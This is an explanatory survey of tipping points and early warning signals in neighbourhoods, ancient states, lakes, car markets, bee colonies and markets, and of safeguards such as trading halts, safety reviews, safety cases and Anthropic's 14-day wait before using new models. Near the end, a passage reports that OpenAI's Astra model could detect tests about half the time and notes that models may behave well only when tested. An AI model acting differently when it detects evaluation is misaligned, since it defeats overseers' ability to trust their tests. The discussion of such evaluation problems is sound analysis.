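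Tipping points may need to be estimated for each neighborhood or school rather than for each city. *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points* (Blair, 2017) estimated one for every tract and found that the average rose from 15% in 1970 to 42% in 2010. Over those years, racial attitudes explained less and less of the difference between cities, while the other housing open to white households explained more. *Beyond Racial Attitudes* (Blair, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about attitudes and housing using 38,000 tracts. A draft paper on Los Angeles schools, *School Segregation and the Identification of Tipping Points* (Caetano and Maheshri, 2012), estimated that over 60% of schools had a tipping point. The published version, *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior* (Caetano and Maheshri, 2017), stresses how much schools differ, both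 in where their tipping points lie and in whether they have one. All these estimates depend on the accuracy of models of what parents and homebuyers want.

### Timber from the Pueblo Southwest

Censuses taken ten years apart are too infrequent to show how a community recovers from a bad year. Archaeologists have a yearly record, covering several centuries, of building by the ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, who farmed the area where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. The record comes from the rings in thousands of timber beams, which show the year each tree was cut.

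Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used this record to study the ends of four periods. Each time, people abandoned many settlements and changed how they lived. Building often slowed, for example during a drought, and usually recovered soon afterwards. But in the decades before the transformations of about 700, 890 and 1145, recovery took longer. Signs of violence also increased. There was a drought near the end of each period, but the same societies had come through other droughts, so drought alone is a poor explanation. This is the pattern one would expect from the cubic equation.

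In the fourth case, however, farmers left the region altogether in the late 1200s without any earlier loss of resilience. A severe drought and conflict with outsiders may have been enough to drive them out. Three out of four is suggestive, but all four cases come from one region, and Scheffer and colleagues picked them because a transformation had happened. The study therefore provides evidence about how these societies changed, but it can't be used to estimate how often societies tip.

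### Whether old states are more fragile

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues examined hundreds of premodern states, such as kingdoms and empires, to find out whether risk grows with age more generally. They used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that something will end in the next year given that it has lasted until now. This method can distinguish a real increase in risk with age from the fact that older states have had more time for something to go wrong.

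The yearly risk that a state would end rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. For illustration, suppose the risk climbs steadily from 0.2% a year at a state's founding to 0.8% at age 200 and then stays there. A new state would have an 87% chance of lasting another 50 years, compared with 67% for a state that is already 200 or 300 years old.

A long stable period is therefore poor evidence that a state will stay stable, at least during its first two centuries. The average risk of ending rose over that time, even though fragile states tend to end early, which should lower the risk among the survivors. The same effect makes the later levelling off hard to interpret, since the risk for individual states might have kept rising while the weaker ones dropped out.

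Missing records could exaggerate the pattern. A kingdom that lasted five years may have left no trace, which would make young states look safer than they were. This is less likely to explain why the risk kept rising into a state's second century. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality or institutions that extract wealth might weaken states over time, but survival analysis can't distinguish between these causes.

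A state can also end without crossing a tipping point, for example when a stronger neighbour conquers it without any feedback inside the state. The age effect is better evidence that resilience declines with age than that states have two regimes.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference between the ecosystem and neighbourhood results comes from how researchers grouped their data. Card and colleagues measured each tract's distance from its own city's tipping point. If they had pooled tracts from cities that tip at 5% with tracts from cities that tip at 20%, much of the jump would have blurred into a slope, as in the pond example. Hillebrand's group had to pool sites with different thresholds because nobody had estimated the threshold for each site.

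The feedbacks may also differ between ecosystems and human systems. When one plant species declines, another often grows more in its place, which keeps total growth steady. A homeowner who expects the neighbours to sell may try to sell first, which speeds up the change. But people can also see a change coming and resist it, so human systems need not tip more often than ecosystems.

Historians give each state a founding date and an end date, so every ending looks abrupt in the data, and a state that slowly turned into something else is hard to record. Even a high count of endings would therefore not show how many were tipping points.

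The census data come closest to providing a usable base rate. If nearly 10% of tracts changed drastically in 30 years, roughly one in 300 did so each year. This rate includes drastic change from any cause, so the rate of tipping on that scale must be lower. There is no comparable figure for ecosystems because Hillebrand's measurements don't follow a fixed set of sites through time.

### Why none of these rates fits a society with advanced AI

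The rate of AI-driven regime changes is hard to estimate, partly because there are few comparable cases. Many of the world's nearly 200 countries use models from the same few companies, so a fault in one model could affect many countries together, and they can't be counted as independent cases. If the world as a whole is a single case, its record is too short to rule out much. Even if nobody could point to a global regime change since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a yearly risk of 50% would still produce four years in a row without one about 6% of the time.

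AI is also a new cause of change, whereas the premodern data reflect drought, war and inequality, and the census data reflect race and housing. AI could add reinforcing feedback, for example if officials stop learning to do work that software does for them and so come to depend on it more. It could also add balancing feedback by helping them notice and fix problems sooner. We can't tell from old data which effect will be larger. Old estimates may not hold even when the basic mechanism stays the same. In Blair's estimates, the average tipping point nearly tripled in 40 years, although the mechanism was still households choosing where to live.

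The pace of change is even harder to account for. Risk in premodern states built up over about two centuries, and nobody knows what determined that timescale. If states weaken because each reform adds rules and offices, a society that reorganises its work every few years could weaken much faster. If they weaken because each generation forgets why its grandparents built certain institutions, new technology might make little difference. The speed of change alone can also tip a system, as it did with the grazing animals in O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's model. Records of societies that changed slowly contain almost no information about that danger.

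## Whether an approaching tipping point can be detected

Measurements of a society with advanced AI might show whether it is getting closer to a tipping point, although old records can't show how likely it is to tip. Researchers mostly look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a fold.

### Why recovery slows near a threshold

In the cubic equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, a small displacement from the stable state x\* shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. The recovery rate is

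α = 3x\*² − 1

After a time t, a fraction e^(−αt) of the displacement remains. At the fold, x\* is −0.577 and α is zero, so the state no longer recovers.

Observers can rarely watch one disturbance fade, because new ones arrive in the meantime. But slow recovery also changes the statistics of an ordinary record. If disturbances last longer, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, give the correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart:

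correlation = e^(−αΔ)

Disturbances also pile up, so the state wanders further. If noise adds σ² to the variance of x in each unit of time, recovery removes 2α times the variance, and the two balance when

variance = σ² / (2α)

| r | Recovery rate | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Correlation over one time unit | Variance compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1 |
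| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

Most of the change in variance and correlation comes late. At r = 0.3, the barrier between the regimes has fallen by nine tenths, but the variance has only about doubled. With the noise used earlier to illustrate Kramers' formula, the system would tip by chance after about 100 time units at r = 0.3, so an observer might never see a correlation of 0.83. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, call this a race against the clock.

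If r drifts steadily, the square of the recovery rate falls in nearly a straight line close to the fold, and an analyst can extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero. For the cubic equation, a line through the values at r = 0 and r = 0.3 reaches zero at about 0.37, close to the true fold at 0.385. But Ashwin and colleagues warn that even a very good fit does not guarantee that the trend will continue. If r stopped rising at 0.35, the system would not reach the fold, even though the forecast would have looked just as good.

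### Signals in lakes and car markets

The best evidence that these signals occur outside mathematical models comes from a lake that researchers deliberately altered. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011) chose a lake full of small fish, which eat the tiny animals that graze on algae. Over two summers they added 42 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish, to the 39 already there. The bass bred, producing more than a thousand young in 2009. The researchers used a nearby lake that bass already dominated as a comparison, since unusual weather would affect both.

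Sensors measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, every five minutes. For much of 2009 and the first half of 2010, chlorophyll varied far more in the altered lake than in the other. At times it barely recovered from disturbances, and its correlation from one day to the next was close to 1. By the middle of August 2010, more than a year after these signals began, the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, grazing animals and algae.

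The signals appeared a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganising by then. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal, because they changed the lake slowly, measured it constantly and had a second lake for comparison. They did not establish which mechanism produced the change, so the experiment is better evidence for the signals than for a fold.

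In a later experiment, researchers gradually fertilised a lake and set the alarm level in advance, so they could not adjust it to fit the outcome. According to the University of Virginia, warnings came more than two weeks before an algal bloom.

Global Tipping Points (2023), an international scientific report, provides evidence from a socio-technical system, the car markets of five countries. In Britain, France, Germany and China, petrol and diesel cars lost market share slowly from 2009 to 2019, then abruptly in 2020 as sales of electric and plug-in hybrid cars surged. Before the abrupt drop, variance and correlation both rose in Britain, France and China, but the rise in correlation in Germany was unconvincing. The United States had no abrupt change, and neither indicator rose there.

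This is encouraging, especially the American result, but it covers only five markets, and they share carmakers. New European Union emissions limits also took effect in 2020, so the drop in the European markets may partly have been a response to that abrupt change. Variance can also rise without any loss of stability. If sales of electric cars vary by a tenth of their average, growth from 1% to 3% of the market makes the variance of their share nine times larger, and the variance of the petrol and diesel share rises by the same amount. However, this would not explain the rising correlation.

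*Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) measured recovery more directly, using daily views of car adverts on a British car-selling website from 2018 to 2023. The share of views that went to electric cars jumped after particular events and then fell back, more slowly as the years went on. This slowing is what a fold would produce, but it could also mean that each later event left more people with a lasting interest in electric cars.

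### How often a stable system raises the alarm

A later study found similar patterns in the market share of conventional cars in Europe and China just before the pandemic. The newmobility.news report on the study, *The point of no return* (2026), described early warning signals as always preceding a tipping event. Even if that were true, the signals would be of little use if they also appeared in systems that were not about to tip.

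Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often that happens. They used three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, water fleas that experimenters were pushing toward a crash, and an Antarctic ice core from before a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, then simulated each model 500 times and counted the alarms.

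An analyst who lowers the alarm level will catch more real cases but also raise more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings therefore compared methods at the level that caught 90% of the systems approaching a fold:

| Record | Observations | False alarms from rising variance | False alarms from comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% |
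| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% |

The method in the last column checks which of the two models explains the whole record better. It worked perfectly on the longest record but did slightly worse than variance on the simulated population. When Boettiger and Hastings allowed only 5% false alarms, rising variance caught 25% of the real cases for the simulated population. For the other two it caught about 5%, which is no better than guessing. The conditions were favourable, because every simulated system behaved as the theory assumes.

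False alarms matter more when tipping is rare. If ten of 1,000 hospital wards were approaching a tipping point, a method with 90% detection and 49% false alarms would flag nine of those ten and 485 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be right. Managers would soon ignore them. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) notes that failed predictions, such as Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecasts of famine, have already made the public less willing to trust warnings.

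### The error of studying only systems that tipped

Many tests of warning signals don't count false alarms because they only examine data from before a known collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a Californian criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description the victim gave. The lower courts treated this as strong proof of guilt, although several innocent people might match in a city of millions. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1968.

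To show how the mistake affects warning signals, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations whose conditions never changed. None was approaching a fold, but 266 collapsed by chance. Those 266 were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and correlation beforehand. A population that collapses by chance must first move far from its usual size, and that movement raises both indicators. A researcher who collected only the collapses would conclude that the signals had worked, even though no population had lost resilience.

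In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues analysed 1.67 million attempts at problems by 9,401 users of an online mathematics programme. They found warning signals in 88.2% of the students and concluded that learners lose resilience much as ecosystems do. But their dataset included only students who had stopped early, so it can't show whether the signals are just as common among students who finish.

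Such a high rate among finishers is quite possible. Saqr and colleagues counted a student as showing signals if any of six indicators was unusually far from its running average for two problems in a row. One of the six is 1 minus another, so only five are distinct. If each of the five had a 35% chance of a false alarm in a stable student, independently of the others, 88% of stable students would set off at least one. The real indicators are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how easily combining several weak tests can produce a high overall rate.

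They also point out that 78% of the warnings came in the second half of a student's work and almost none in the first quarter. But their method needed a window of 50 problems and the average student attempted 178, so warnings could hardly occur in the first quarter. For that average student, about 70% of the points at which a warning was possible were in the second half anyway.

For some students, every warning came in the first half. Saqr and colleagues argue that most of these were not false alarms, because the students' average scores later changed by at least 25%. But they measured scores relative to other students, so most averages were close to zero, and a move from 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from about −1 to 1 counts as a 100% change. Only 29% of the changes were statistically significant.

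The signals may still be useful in education. A fair test would apply the same rule to students who finished the programme and compare the two groups' rates at the same point in their work.

### Tests that included survivors

Ecologists have run that kind of test on lakes. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, theory gives stronger reason to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used long plankton records from nine lakes, not all of them shallow. In these records, 44 series led up to an abrupt shift through a fold and 242 did not.

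In O'Brien and colleagues' tests on lake data, most indicators of an approaching transition did no better than chance. The best approach combined several plankton series and was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both margins of error included 50%. A machine-learning program detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the series without one. When the researchers scaled its training data differently, it detected 12% of the transitions and correctly classified 77% of the other series. The researchers had chosen the data preparation that worked best on the lakes that did change, so an ordinary user should expect worse results.

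Part of the problem is that few of the lakes seem to have crossed a fold bifurcation. O'Brien and colleagues looked for an abrupt change, two clusters of states and signs of hysteresis, and found all three in only four of 18 combinations of lake and plankton type. They call even these classifications a best guess. Some of the errors may therefore come from wrong labels, but a lake manager would have no better ones.

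*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared ten honey-bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded hive temperature every 20 minutes. In summer, bees keep a healthy hive near 35°C. Variance and correlation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy hives too.

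Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by the chance that it would rank a random collapsing hive as more at risk than a random surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, chance alone would typically move a score by about 0.2 in either direction. None of these scores is clearly different from what guessing would produce, but the sample is too small to rule out a useful signal.

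In their simulations of a bee colony with slowly rising mortality, variance and correlation became reliable indicators only after about four years of frequent measurements. One year of data gave no lasting signal, however frequent the measurements. Mites can destroy a colony within one or two years, so a reliable signal may come too late. The model also has no fold bifurcation, and a healthy colony shrinks steadily toward zero as mortality rises. This may be why the plain average did slightly better than the more sophisticated indicators.

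### Signals that other fluctuations hide

Hive temperature reflects the season and the bees' food supply as well as the strength of the colony. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen worked out what such a mixture does to the signals. Because such a system usually slows down in only one direction near a fold, someone who measures a different direction sees the slowing mixed with fluctuations that have nothing to do with the fold. If the two are independent, their variances add:

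measured variance = σ² / (2α) + constant

Here σ² counts only the noise that reaches the measurement through the slowing direction. If the unrelated fluctuations in the cubic equation have nine times the variance of x at r = 0, the measured variance starts at 10 units. By r = 0.3, the variance of x has more than doubled, but the measured variance has risen only 13%, to 11.3. At r = 0.38, just short of the fold, the measured variance still has not quite doubled.

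The signal eventually appears, because α falls to zero while the constant stays the same, but by then there may be little time left to act. An analyst who ignores the mixture will also think the tipping point is further away than it is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that a lack of signals is not evidence of safety. Noise that is correlated over time makes the variance rise faster near the fold, but it also makes the variance harder to estimate, so an observer needs a longer record.

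A hospital director who tracks only the total number of patients could miss a dangerous trend on one ward. Measuring each ward separately would help, as long as someone knew which wards were at risk.

### When there is no warning to find

Critical slowing down comes from a gradual approach to a fold, so a system that tips in another way may give no warning. If r jumps from 0 to 0.4, the recovery rate stays at 2 until the jump, which eliminates the lower stable state. No analysis of the earlier record could have predicted the jump. Knight Capital's trading records from before its faulty software update would have been equally uninformative.

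A large shock can tip a system whose conditions have been constant for years. At a steady r = 0.3, variance and correlation have no trend, but a kick of 0.6 still pushes the state over the threshold. An observer with records from r = 0 could tell that recovery had slowed and that the system was vulnerable, but not when the kick would come. Saqr and colleagues suggest that sudden events, such as a family moving house, may explain some of the 11.8% of students who dropped out without any signals.

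Fast change leaves too little time to estimate variance or correlation, which takes many observations under nearly constant conditions. If r rises from 0 to 0.4 within a few time units, there are no such periods. In the model of rate-induced tipping, recovery weakens soon after conditions start to change at a constant rate and then stays at its new level, so there is no long trend to extrapolate.

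Cascades can combine slow and fast change. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system that pushes a faster one, with the push growing much more quickly when the slow system tips. An observer may get plenty of warning for the slow system, but the warning for the fast one may last only as long as the slow system takes to tip. For example, if a regional health service declined for ten years and then broke down over one winter, its hospitals would have weeks of warning instead of years.

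Even a slow drift toward a threshold can give no warning if the feedback starts abruptly. On the imaginary ward, crowding slows discharges only above 24 patients, so a surplus of two patients shrinks by half a patient a day whether five or 5.5 patients arrive each day. Only a surplus large enough to push the ward past 24 clears more slowly. A manager would see no change in small daily fluctuations but might see one in how the ward recovers from bad weekends.

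### What a test on AI agents or institutions would need

Groups of AI agents are a good place to test the signals because experimenters can run hundreds of identical groups and record every choice. In De Marzo's equation for agents that copy the majority, the recovery rate is

α = 1 − β(1 − m²)

where β is conformity and m is the lead of one opinion over the other. Take a group with β = 2 that has settled on the opinion its agents do not favour. Its recovery rate is 0.52 when their bias toward the other opinion is 0.2, and 0.18 when the bias is 0.26, just below the limit of 0.27. With no bias it would be 0.83. If the equation is right, such a group should slow down measurably before it switches.

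A test would need four kinds of groups: some in which researchers slowly increase the bias or the number of committed agents, some in which that increase stops just short of the threshold, some that receive all their committed agents at once, and some in which nothing changes. With 300 unchanged groups, researchers could measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 2.5 percentage points. They should choose the alarm level using one batch of groups and test it on another batch with different models, group sizes and memory lengths.

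Tests of warning signals should also include groups that have only one regime but recover slowly. With β = 0.95 and no bias, a group's recovery rate is only 0.05, but it has no second regime to tip into. Its slow recovery alone would make it look close to tipping.

Random fluctuations shrink as groups grow, which makes them harder to measure in very large populations. Experimenters can instead measure recovery directly by changing a few agents' answers and timing how long the group takes to return to its previous state. They could repeat this at each stage of the drift.

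Institutions are much harder to test. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.42 takes roughly 200 observations at each level, one time unit apart. With 50 at each level, the random error in the difference would be about 0.19, more than half the difference. A hospital that counts its patients daily collects 200 observations in seven months, but an annual staff survey would take 200 years. Global Tipping Points notes that interviews and surveys are expensive and usually too infrequent for this purpose.

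The records would have to cover many similar institutions, including those that never changed regime. If one hospital in 100 changed regime each year, 1,000 hospitals would provide only about ten cases a year. Researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a regime change, and track conditions such as staffing, arrivals and the share of work done by AI. They would also need a log of outside events. For example, posts on social media can become more strongly correlated because a holiday is approaching, and an analyst who didn't account for the holiday could mistake this for a loss of resilience.

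People may also respond to the warnings. If managers hire more nurses after an alarm and the ward stays calm, the alarm will look false even if it was right. Researchers could avoid this by calculating alarms on past records that no manager had seen analysed, using only the data available on each date. They would also need to know the date of every software update and measure the baseline again after each one, because a new AI program can change how much a ward's numbers normally vary.

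## Safeguards against crossing a threshold

Some safeguards work even without warning that a system is nearing a threshold. They can keep the system further from the threshold, slow the change in its conditions, stop failures from spreading, or make it possible to undo the damage.

### What a safeguard can change

Spare capacity keeps a system away from its threshold. Suppose each line in the earlier grid of three 100-unit lines normally carries no more than 66 units. If any one fails, the other two will carry at most 99 each. Grid operators plan by a similar rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single part. In this example the rule leaves a third of the capacity idle almost all the time, which makes that capacity an obvious place to cut costs.

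Introducing a change in stages slows it down, which helps where speed alone can tip a system. It also limits how many people a mistake affects before someone notices. CrowdStrike sent out its faulty update of July 2024 without first trying it on a small group of customers. About 8.5 million computers crashed, although the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of those computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. But a small trial finds only faults that appear on a small scale. For example, trying out a discharge program at one hospital wouldn't show how ten such programs would compete for beds.

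Separation stops failures from spreading through connections, though with the ten banks it made smaller losses more damaging. Diversity protects against a shared fault. Suppose any discharge program has a 1% chance each year of developing a dangerous fault. If ten hospitals use the same program, all ten have a 1% chance of failing together. If each uses a different program, the chance that at least one hospital fails rises to almost 10%, but all ten will practically never fail in the same year. A director whose board counts incidents may prefer the shared program because it makes incidents rarer.

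Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, may come too late. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Many could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Skills can be even harder to restore. A hospital can quickly switch off the software that plans its discharges, but if the nurses who used to plan them have left, nobody can take over the work.

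### Trading halts in New York and Shanghai

For almost 40 years, stock exchanges have halted trading when prices fall too far. The halts are meant to interrupt the feedback between falling prices and selling, and to give buyers time to arrive.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, and the American markets adopted market-wide halts the next year. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* notes that these halts took effect only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. The exchanges had set the limits in points, so the limits became a smaller percentage of the index as share prices rose. By 1997 the first limit, 350 points, was about 4.5% of the index. Trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after it resumed, the index reached the second limit of 550 points, about 7%, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then switched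 to much wider limits, set as percentages.

The flash crash of 2010 stopped at about 9%, just short of the lowest market-wide limit then in force. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the market-wide limits. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close now stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* dates these rules to 2013.

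They first took effect in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

| Date | Time the fall reached 7% | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30, one second after opening | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | 5.2% |

The index never triggered the 13% halt. The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so they were judging a system they ran or used. They also couldn't observe how the same four days would have gone without a halt.

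Critics of halts worry about a magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming hurry to sell before it. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit. This is weak evidence, because prices must fall just before they reach a limit, whether or not anyone fears the halt. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, when the index still includes yesterday's prices for shares that haven't begun to trade. As today's prices replace them, the index can drop quickly even if nobody is selling faster. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, which counts against a magnet effect.

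The case for a magnet effect is stronger in China. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. These limits were almost the same, in percentage terms, as the ones that had failed in New York in 1997. The index reached both on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that the approaching limit had led some investors to sell early.

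Chinese investors had other reasons to sell, since the currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no halts in force, the Shanghai market fell by about 5% and no further. One day proves little, but it allows a comparison between trading with and without halts, which the American evidence lacks.

### How a safeguard can create a threshold

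A rule that halts trading when an index falls 7% creates a threshold that investors can act on before the index reaches it. An investor who needs cash can sell when the index is down 6.9% but not when it is down 7%. Without the rule, the larger fall would be barely worse than the smaller one.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors, compares the same imaginary market with and without a trading halt rule, according to MIT Sloan. The rule generally lowered share prices. In the model, optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they have to reduce their debts before one begins. They sell to pessimists, who will pay less, and the price moves closer to the limit that triggers a halt.

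A hypothetical example shows why the spacing of limits matters. Suppose that when an index is d percentage points above a limit, each further point of decline frightens investors into selling, which lowers the index by another 1/d of a point. Six points above the limit, the extra loss is a sixth of a point. Within one point of the limit, each point of decline causes more than another point, and the index keeps falling to the limit without any further bad news. After the first Chinese halt, the next limit was two points away, so the index had to fall only one more point to enter this range. After an American halt at 7%, the next limit is six points away, so the index would have to fall five more points.

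Other safeguards that act all at once can have the same effect. A relay that disconnects an overloaded power line protects that line but may overload others. If the imaginary ward announces that it will close to new patients at 26, ambulance crews may rush to deliver theirs at 24, causing the ward to close on a day when it would otherwise have coped. Turning away a few of the least urgent cases at 22 and a few more at 24 would give crews less reason to rush.

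### Safety reviews before a modification

Chemical plants need to catch mistakes such as the temporary pipe at Flixborough before they restart. Since 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to review any change to their chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making it, except for like-for-like replacements. The review must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorise it. The plant must also train the affected workers before it restarts.

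Such a rule would have required someone at Flixborough to explain why the pipe would hold. But the rule helps only if staff recognise that they are making a change. In 1998 a storm cut the power to a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, while a large drum was partly full of hot, tarry oil. Workers couldn't cool the drum in the usual way, so they left it for more than a day and then opened it. The oil was still so hot that it caught fire, killing six people. The US Chemical Safety Board used the case to argue that plants should also review unusual departures from procedure.

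Small changes that each pass review can together use up the whole margin. At five arrivals a day, the imaginary ward can absorb eight extra patients. Suppose each of ten changes, such as a new clinic or a longer list of operations, adds a tenth of an arrival a day and lowers the ward's resilience by 0.8 of a patient. A reviewer who allows any change that lowers resilience by less than one patient from the day before will approve all ten, after which the calm regime no longer exists. If the rule is instead that the ward must always be able to absorb four extra patients, the reviewer will approve five changes and refuse the sixth.

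Changes can also interact, as they did on the ward when both the nurse and the pharmacist stopped checking prescriptions. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and a reviewer who assesses the changes one at a time will not examine any of those pairs.

OSHA partly makes up for this by requiring plants to update their analysis of the whole process at least every five years. The update can catch accumulated changes, though many can build up in five years. It is also the only one of these reviews that would catch gradual changes nobody proposed, such as the retirement of experienced staff.

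### Safety cases and the conditions they assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must revise the case when they make a major change.

A safety case for the ward's discharge program might claim that the program harms no more than one patient in 1,000. Suppose the program wrongly sends home one patient in 200, and visiting nurses catch nine in ten of these mistakes. The program then harms one patient in 2,000, and the claim holds. If the visits end, it harms one in 200. If the safety case lists the visits as a condition, staff would then have to rewrite it, but they would notice this only if someone was counting visits.

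In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and co-authors proposed making such updates routine for advanced AI. Under their scheme, developers attach measurable indicators to the assumptions in a safety case and reopen the case when an indicator shows that an assumption may no longer hold. Developers cannot monitor assumptions they didn't think to write down, however, and cautious thresholds for reopening a case will produce false alarms.

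Legislative proposals mostly tie reviews to new models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking for a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) or using one internally. Such assessments would catch a step change in the model, but not a gradual change in how much customers depend on an old one.

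Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports such assessments, suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a determined company could game any report, however it was specified. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder than a safety case, but it doesn't require regulators to judge whether a safety argument is sound.

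### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it will test a different safeguard, waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

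The wait mainly limits speed. If a company needs 60 days to build a better model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days. If AI cuts the work to seven days, the same wait triples the cycle to 21. The wait slows development most when progress is fastest, although researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Nobody knows the critical rate for a society adapting to AI, so nobody can say whether either delay would be enough.

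The wait also gives staff time to find faults. If a fault shows itself at random, once every T days on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−t/T):

| Average time between appearances | Seen in 14 days | Seen in 60 days | Seen in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 100 days | 13% | 45% | 59% |
| 1 year | 4% | 15% | 22% |

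Two weeks is therefore enough to find common faults but not rare ones. These figures assume that staff use the model as they will later and recognise the fault when they see it. Nobody uses the model for capabilities research during the wait, so its behaviour in that work can be observed only if someone tests it separately. A model may also behave well because it detects a test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. Two weeks is also too short to show whether researchers gradually stop checking a model's work.

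Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei's essay doesn't say who will check that the company keeps to the 14 days. An outside evaluator with access to records of which jobs used the new model could settle both points. Anthropic already has such evaluators on its premises, so this would be a fairly small step.

### Who pays for slack and delay

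The main objection to all these safeguards is that they cost money and a competitor may go without them. Suppose a firm spends 2% of its revenue each year on spare capacity, which prevents a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost five years' revenue. The spare capacity is well worth buying, because the expected loss without it is 5% of revenue a year. But a rival without it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and will look more profitable in each of those years.

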